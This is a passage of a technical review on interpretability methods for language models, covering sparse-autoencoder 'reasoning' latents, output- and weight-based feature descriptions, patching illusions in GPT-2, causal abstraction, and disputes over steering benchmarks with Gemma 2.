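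To test whether the latents respond to wording, they inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually precede them. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. With Galichin's dictionary, the figures were 77% and 59%. These percentages include small effects and use whichever way of inserting the tokens worked best, which gives each latent several chances to fail the test. If only large effects are counted, the figures for that dictionary fall to 46% and 25%.

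Gemini 3 Pro then tried to find counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining latents in each of 14 combinations. It guessed what a latent detected, wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and reworded reasoning passages so that they should not. An invented passage counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the original passages, and a reworded one counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature under this procedure. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or "The problem asks". The result would be more informative alongside the same test on latents with undisputed labels, since a determined search might find counterexamples for some of those too.

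The two studies tested different latents. Ma and colleagues did not use ReasonScore, so their 100 candidates from Galichin's dictionary may include few of the 46. They steered with only three latents, in Gemma 3 12B. Two of these lowered accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%, which are large drops, though the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. The steering experiment does not contradict the gains Galichin reported, because it used a different model and did not first search for latents that help.

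Their labels also differ. Galichin's group described many of its latents as representing uncertainty or reflection. Such a latent might correctly stop activating when a text is reworded to keep the logic but remove every sign of doubt, though this would still count against the label "reasoning". Amplifying a latent that responds to hesitant wording could still improve answers, because the model may write "wait" and then check its work. Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple changes in wording can improve scores on these benchmarks. The steering results support the claim that some of the latents help the model solve problems, but they do not show that those latents represent the reasoning itself.

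In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used patching instead of amplification. They copied a small set of latents from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one, in two Pythia models solving school mathematics problems. This significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The rise is evidence that the larger model's latents carry something useful, but that might be only a cue that a worked solution is under way. Researchers still cite the original claim in its strong form. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes ReasonScore as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

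### Descriptions based on outputs

If activating text is an unreliable guide to a latent's effect, researchers can try describing the effect directly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with the usual method, which relies on activating text. The first needs no text. It multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second fixes the latent at a high value on 32 short random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

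In one of their examples, the passages that activate a latent are about competition in business and finance, while the words it promotes are about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the latent promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone.

The researchers tested each description against both the inputs that activate the latent and the latent's effect on outputs. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the latent and two random others in turn, and a judge had to say which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

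For latents in the main activations of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, while those from the two output-based methods passed 55% and 57% of the time. Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test. A combination of all three methods beat each of them on both tests, so knowing a latent's effect also helped predict when it would be active. The team acknowledges that the output test is noisy. Output-based descriptions also cannot easily express something like a token's position in a sentence, because no word naturally stands for it.

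For 100 latents, the team compared the description based on activating text with the one based on the output matrix. The two were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the output description was a more general version of the other, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The team considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two may agree less often for an ordinary latent.

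Output descriptions can also reveal latents that researchers have mistaken for useless. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of latents are "dead", meaning that no passage in the reference text activates them, so a method that relies on activating text has no examples to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the words that these latents promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the model's main activations and 9% of those in another part of each layer. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, which suggests that the latents respond to individual tokens in unusual positions.

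### Descriptions based on weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, which first appeared in January, use only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. They treat a latent as two directions, the one its encoder reads and the one its decoder writes. For latent i, they calculate

inputᵢ = wᵢ · E
outputᵢ = norm(dᵢ) · U

where wᵢ is the encoder's direction, dᵢ is the decoder's, E holds the vectors that represent tokens at the input, U holds those that score tokens at the output, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before scoring. The result is one number per token on each side. High input numbers mark tokens that should activate the latent, and high output numbers mark tokens that the latent should promote.

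A latent counts as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, their vectors are similar, and a few tokens dominate the scores. On the output side, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met all three conditions. That share depends on the thresholds, each of which the researchers set at the median for one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When a language model judged the latents without being shown the results, its judgments mostly matched the classification.

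Liu and Deng then ablated latents that had passed. They paired each with a latent that had failed but was active at the same token and made an equally large contribution. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, ablating the latent that had passed changed the score of its predicted token more than ablating the other did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the latents that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Some effect on that score is expected, because the latent's direction feeds into the output scores. The test shows that the later layers do not cancel this effect, but not that it usually alters what the model writes.

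A single description would hide differences between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents have a clear meaning on the input side and almost none on the output side. The pattern reverses in later layers, and over half the latents in the last layer clearly promote particular tokens. In the Gemma models, which use the same token vectors for input and output, the two sides give similar results, and the share of latents with a clear meaning is highest in the early and late layers.

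Most Gemma latents have no clear meaning in terms of output tokens, and some of these may direct attention instead. A model's attention heads match a query from one token with keys from earlier tokens, and this determines which tokens they take information from. Liu and Deng multiply a latent's direction by the weights that produce queries and keys in the next layer to predict whether the latent changes which earlier tokens a token attends to or how much later tokens attend to it. They find that this role is most common in the middle layers. Neither a list of promoted tokens nor a summary of activating passages would reveal it.

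### What discovery scores leave out

Researchers often find latents for a behaviour by ranking how strongly their activity correlates with it, then ablate or steer with the best ones. The October 2026 analysis by Guo and colleagues, whose proof and "Turkish" example appeared earlier, explains why such a ranking can mislead. For an edit that changes the activation h by Δ(h), they define the quantity of interest as

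α = E[ Δ(h) · ∇F(h) ]

where F is the output being studied, such as the log-probability of the right answer, ∇F is its gradient, and E is the average over prompts. For a small edit, α is approximately the average effect.

Suppose an activation has two components that are always equal in ordinary text, but the output depends on only one of them. The other component correlates perfectly with the output, so a probe fitted to it predicts a large effect, but editing it alone has no effect. In real models, many components vary together like this. The model's response to small changes may also differ from the trend across prompts. Ablating a latent changes the activation most where the latent is most active, and the model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive there.

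Guo's group selected latents in four models with a method that controls false discoveries. In all four, the typical α was only 3% to 5% as large as the effect a probe implied. But in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect when ablated even though the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these were inactive on the last token, which was the only token the probe used, but active earlier in the prompt.

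Gradients were much better for choosing latents to steer with. In 16 of 28 comparisons, the latent with the largest estimated α also had the largest measured effect. The discovery score was highest for the latent with the largest effect in three comparisons, and the probe's coefficient in one. The steering strength in these comparisons was about the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the gradient's predictions were far off for most latents because the model's response was no longer linear. A gradient also requires the researcher to choose an output to measure, so it cannot replace the search for latents whose role nobody has guessed.

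### How often the two kinds of evidence agree

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, they measured how well labels predicted activity on new text, and how well steering with 100 latents introduced the intended concept while the model still followed instructions and wrote fluently. The rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so of two dictionaries chosen at random, the one with better labels was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

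The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among dictionaries with about 50 active latents per token. It fell as more latents were active, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. All the dictionaries had mean scores below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, because most latents steered badly.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This roughly doubled the steering scores, but each dictionary's percentage improvement had almost no correlation with label quality (−0.07). The correlation does not establish their conclusion that interpretability may be irrelevant or even harmful among the most effective latents, because it uses percentage improvements rather than final scores. A dictionary that starts low can improve a lot and still end up with a lower score than one that started high.

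Their figures describe whole dictionaries. For individual latents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo's team that several activity-based scores correlate negatively with a score based on interventions. The two types of score may be higher for different kinds of latent, so the correlation doesn't mean that a good label makes a latent ineffective. A latent that responds to a particular word in the input is easy to label from activating text, but one that promotes a particular word may be active in many contexts and so be harder to label this way.

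How often descriptions of a latent's activity and effect agree therefore varies. They were similar for 41 of the 100 well-described latents that Gur-Arieh's team compared, and a latent's correlation with a behaviour often fails to predict even whether ablating the latent will increase or decrease that behaviour. Agreement seems most likely for sparse-dictionary latents tied to particular words, and when researchers measure activity on the same tokens and task as the intervention. A broad label such as "reasoning" meets none of these conditions, so it needs separate evidence for what activates the latent and for what the latent does.

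## Whether a successful intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

An intervention can change the output as an explanation predicts and still mislead, because it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction, copying only the part of an activation along that direction from one run of the model into another.

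### Patching along a diagonal

Suppose one component of a model computes just two numbers. The first is 1 if a text has a certain property and −1 if it doesn't, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every text. The model detects the property elsewhere, and this component contributes nothing.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. If a is the activation to copy from and b is the one to edit, the result is

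b′ = b + ((a − b) · v) v

For a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), the difference a − b is (2, 0), and the edit adds (1, 1) to b, which gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes. Patching from b into a gives (0, −1), which moves the output in the opposite direction. Neither (0, 1) nor (0, −1) ever occurs without an intervention, but the model behaves as if the text had gained or lost the property, so the researcher may conclude that the model represents the property along the diagonal.

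The effect depends on patching along a direction that combines both numbers. Patching only the first number doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use it, and patching only the second replaces 0 with 0. Replacing both numbers gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, the second dormant, and the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

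### The illusion in GPT-2

They looked for it in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. Earlier work on the circuit had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name comes first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The team used distributed alignment search to learn one direction among these neurons and another in the main activations that pass from layer to layer.

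The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name falls on average, as a percentage of the original preference. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Neurons: the same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
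| Neurons: all of them | −8% | 0% |
| Main activations: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main activations: the same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Main activations: all of them | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying activations along the direction among the neurons moves the model almost halfway to the wrong name. But removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates most of the effect, and copying all the neurons slightly favours the right name, much as in the two-number example. Later components together read every direction in the main activations, so for those activations the team defined the disconnected part as whatever the heads that pick the name ignore. The effect in the main activations remains both when that part is removed and when the main activations are copied in full.

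A layer of neurons can have many disconnected directions. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights map their activations to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The team found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that changed the model's answers to factual prompts, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or copied the activations of all the neurons. In layers 20 to 35, intervening on a single direction of this kind was nearly equivalent to a popular method of fact editing, which overwrites a fact by adjusting the weights of one layer. A successful edit therefore doesn't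 show that the layer had stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most layers of neurons that lie between two components, where one passes a signal to the other through the main activations.

### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should find.

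Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary texts vary activations along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number therefore carries x to the output. If x is 1, patching in the third number from a run where x is 5 makes the output 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third number's direction, the patch makes the output only 1.8. A direction that Makelov's team had called faithful thus seems to fail that team's own test.

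This result depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the calculation leaves it short. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, and restoring that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. Their broader doubt about the test still holds, because the diagonal between the first two numbers, which is the illusory direction here, also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. The test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the three numbers can swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, a rotation like that would have to mix neurons with other parts of the model, and they argue that these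 parts have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also find the experiments weak. GPT-2 Small gets the names right 91.6% of the time, so they read a direction that switches 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in preference can be trivial, such as a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper defends its measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

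Their objection to the factual experiment is more serious. The team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce the other fact's answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this flaw because its tests used new names and sentence templates.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find a direction for name position in the main activations after layer 8, and both think distributed alignment search can find real structure. When Wu's group repeated the search, it got similar figures, with interventions on the main activations switching 70% of answers and interventions on the neurons switching 4%. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had helped write parts of the original paper and became a co-author of its ICLR 2024 version.

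In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) suggest that the dispute disappears once each side states its goal, since an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour is useful even if it misdescribes the mechanism. That may satisfy someone who only wants control, but it leaves open whether the unedited model uses the direction. The neurons of layer 8 may play no part in the task, or they may contain two signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first account, because the second would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

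### Learned directions that outdo the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-number example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), so the two diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, which add up to zero. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect, and a training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such directions.

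On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. The researchers then kept the method but trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the text, and it came close to doing so in tests on fourteen models. Most of the excess had therefore come from the training objective. In GPT-2 Small, however, even the direction trained this way moved the answer somewhat further than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

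Copying the whole activation is a convenient control because it requires no training. It is less informative for RAVEL, where copying everything also changes the attributes that should stay the same.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even if an intervention engages the model's ordinary computation, other explanations might still fit the same results, as in the earlier "inning" example. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways.

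They first looked for circuits that could do the task on their own, and then for logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also worked in the opposite order, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

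These counts assume that every step is a logic gate and that an explanation is valid if it scores perfectly on the chosen criterion. Two explanations count as different if they use different gates or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 may differ only slightly. The search for circuits also leaves out what the excluded neurons do in the full network. The team suggests that a stricter criterion should account for these neurons.

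As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced both counts, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks. Nobody can run a full count on a language model, but in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

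### Matching any algorithm with an unrestricted mapping

The rotation in distributed alignment search is a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, on five assumptions:

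- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the match is possible because each input produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible mapping can work like a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's output and selects an activation that makes the network produce that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

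In practice, flexible mappings did better than the theorem guarantees. Sutter and colleagues tried to match an algorithm for the task with names to Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible mappings, the match was perfect for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear mapping approached a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

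The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. When the researchers tested a nonlinear mapping on names absent from its training data, it failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, and Wu and colleagues had asked for the same precaution in the factual experiment.

### Edits outside the normal range

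The diagonal patch works by producing an activation that the model never computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many ordinary edits do the same, even when they use values from real runs. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The team also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search and reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, shifted activations in real networks away from their natural distribution.

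Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A shift that has no effect on the final answer may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls, each addressing a different alternative explanation. Using replacement values that occur naturally avoids extreme settings, such as the amplification by up to 15 times in some published experiments. Making edits of the same size in other directions shows whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. Measuring behaviour that should stay the same shows whether the edit changed more than the intended property.

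A diagonal patch in a large model could pass all of these tests. The value copied along the diagonal occurs naturally, few other directions would move the output the same way, and unrelated answers might not change. Copying the whole activation and removing the disconnected part are better suited to this problem.

Checking whether the edited activation looks natural is not a reliable alternative. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't alter the models' normal behaviour. Liu and Chen then switched them off to identify false successes, the edits that had worked because of a planted pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.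 As a result, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying false successes, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46.

Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the model. They kept each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

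They then applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on a verb-agreement task, but only when the researchers kept the search from using the direction that carried the real signal. These low rates don't show how common Makelov's illusion is, because the edits were to the main activations, where Makelov and colleagues also expected fewer problems, and because the test often misses unusual combinations.

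Researchers can also discourage unnatural edits during training. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that kept edited activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy. In GPT-2, nearly all successes relied mainly on planted pathways until Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers, which cut the share to under 5%. The penalty did not remove these false successes when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the genuine signal.

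### Restrictions and independent tests

Defenders of causal evidence can answer Sutter and colleagues by allowing only linear mappings, since the theorem doesn't apply to those. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. The lack of known cases only weakly supports the restriction, because most searches have used linear methods, which would have missed nonlinear variables. Sutter and colleagues accept linear mappings where researchers have independent reasons to think the features are linear.

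But linearity doesn't solve the other two problems. The diagonal patch is linear, and the many explanations of the XOR network required only logic gates assigned to neurons. The defence therefore also needs several tests whose results would be unlikely to agree if the explanation were wrong.

The evidence for the name-position direction in GPT-2 Small shows such agreement. Makelov and colleagues checked that the effect survived without the disconnected part, and also calculated which direction the later heads' attention is most sensitive to. They did this without training on patched outputs, yet the result had a cosine of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The calculated and learned directions both clearly separated sentences by the order of the names. The team also confirmed that the earlier heads, which circuit work had identified as the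 source of the signal, write to the learned direction. A dormant direction would have failed this last test, since nothing in the model writes the signal to it.

Most of these checks, including removing the disconnected part, were possible only because other researchers had already worked out by hand which heads send the signal and which receive it. Nobody has done this for most features in larger models, so researchers have to rely on the more general controls.

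## Why steering tests on the same Gemma 2 models disagree

Three studies that steered Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope latents reached very different conclusions, although tests of steering should be easier to settle than disputes about mechanisms, at least when they use the same models and dictionaries. Steering only has to make a model write about the intended concept, so it can succeed even if it bypasses the mechanism the model normally uses. In January 2025, the first study found that latents performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Later that year, the second found well-chosen latents competitive with supervised methods, and in May 2026 the third reported results close to those of fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different latents and calculated their scores differently.

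### The AxBench result

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling a model on 500 concepts. The concepts are automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and their labels. Each concept therefore comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it.

The benchmark has two tasks. For detection, a language model writes texts with and without the concept, and each method tries to tell them apart. The score is the AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, Gemma receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model then rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

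score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into a useless answer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the third of the three studies, gives examples. With a "China" latent turned up, Gemma answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The judge rated the answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. That response got ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

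AxBench averaged steering scores over two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting, in which a language model writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for latents. The gap between difference in means and latents varied by layer, and at layer 31 of the 9B model their scores were close, at 0.158 and 0.140. Latents still clearly failed to beat the simpler methods, even though the concepts came from the dictionaries' own labels.

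Poor labels could have explained the latents' low scores, so AxBench also selected latents without relying on Neuronpedia. It used labelled examples to find the latent whose highest activation in a text best indicated each concept. The latents chosen this way were much better at detecting concepts, raising the average score from 0.695 to 0.917, but they were no better at steering, where the score stayed at 0.157.

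### Latents that change the next word

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that latents performed poorly in AxBench because they were not selected for their effects. They distinguish latents that mainly detect something in the input from latents that mainly promote words in the output, and define a score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most when projected through the model's output matrix.

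The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They find whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without. A score near 1 means that the model has become almost certain to write one of the favoured words next.

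Two latents in Gemma 2 show how input and output scores can differ. One in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model continue "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

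Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with the word they detected. For example, amplifying a latent that detected "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

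To test steering, the team first counted how many of a latent's 20 favoured tokens appeared in short continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Some of this gain is expected, because the output score already measures whether amplifying the latent makes the same 20 tokens more likely. Keeping only latents from later layers, where output scores are higher, raised the average to about 0.8, so layer choice explains only part of the gain.

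AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the concept in the label and isn't given the 20 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, latents with output scores of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for latents at those layers. The team describes this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods.

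### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Without the filter, the same experiment scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Adding the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 but only by 1.2 at layer 31. The filter therefore accounts for about 70% of the apparent gain over AxBench at layer 20 and 25% at layer 31. The rest came from other differences between the two studies.

Arad and colleagues suggest two such differences. They had to sample their own instructions because AxBench did not publish the ones it used, and judge models can be unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

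The tests also average their ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each text, then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five texts, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. This never gives a lower score than AxBench's method and can give a much higher one. Suppose one response is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction (c = 2, i = 0, f = 2), and another is fluent and follows the instruction but omits the concept (c = 0, i = 2, f = 2). AxBench's method scores both 0, for an average of 0. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2. A steering method that never produces the concept and a relevant answer in the same text can therefore score fairly well.

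This matters most for the comparison with other methods, because the team copied the other methods' scores from AxBench. They report that at layer 31, filtered latents beat every other method they class as representation-based. That class excludes LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that also edits activations, which scored 0.764. The best of the other methods in the class was AxBench's own ReFT-r1, which scored 0.401. It learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. But unfiltered latents had already reached 0.387 under the new scoring, and nobody knows what ReFT-r1 would have scored under it. The copied scores are also averages over all the concepts at that layer, while the filtered score covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter.

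Only the comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents within the study avoids these problems. It supports the claim that output scores help select latents for steering in Gemma 2 9B, more clearly at layer 20 than at layer 31.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected the labels as well as the latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of tokens in each post on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pairing of a latent and a tag by

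F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct predictions of the tag, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of tagged posts missed. The weight w adjusts the score as if every tag occurred in one post in 1,000. For a tag that really occurs in 2% of posts, w is about 20, so one false alarm costs as much as 20 misses. They arrived at this severe setting by trial and error, and suggest that it works well because people often mention a topic in a post without tagging it.

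They then dropped rare tags and latents with output scores below 0.001, kept the 50 best pairs from each forum, and tested these on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For several forums, the pairs' average scores were close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 in the 9B model. Prompting was still clearly better. The team had tuned its settings only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 was a fair test of whether the settings work on another layer.

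The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as in the earlier study. LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, many of which are narrower or vaguer than a Stack Exchange tag. Prompting scored better with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because simple topics are easier for Gemma to write about, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between latents and prompting on the concept rating alone was wide with Neuronpedia's labels but nearly closed with the tags.

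They also separated the effect of the new labels from the effect of choosing different latents. The latents chosen by their method steered better than random latents even when both had their original Neuronpedia labels. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the choice of latents rather than the new labels.

Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. This surprised the researchers, because the rest of the procedure uses only a latent's activity, which Arad and colleagues had concluded is a poor guide to how well it steers. The result is also hard to reconcile with AxBench, where choosing latents that were better detectors did not improve steering. One possible explanation is that the two studies selected for different kinds of detector. AxBench used a latent's highest activation in each text, which one word can determine. Jørgensen and Hansen measured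 how much of the post the latent was active on, which favours latents that follow a topic throughout, and they penalised false alarms heavily. A latent that follows a topic throughout and rarely gives false alarms may be more likely to represent the topic itself than a word associated with it. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both selection rules on the same concepts.

The judge may also have underrated some latents. With a "Spain" latent turned up, Gemma wrote a comment in Spanish inside some code, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. With a "training" latent turned up, Gemma filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), which also got 0. In the second case, the problem may instead have been the label, since "bodybuilding" would have described the effect better. A small trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favoured one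 steering method over another.

### Steering strength

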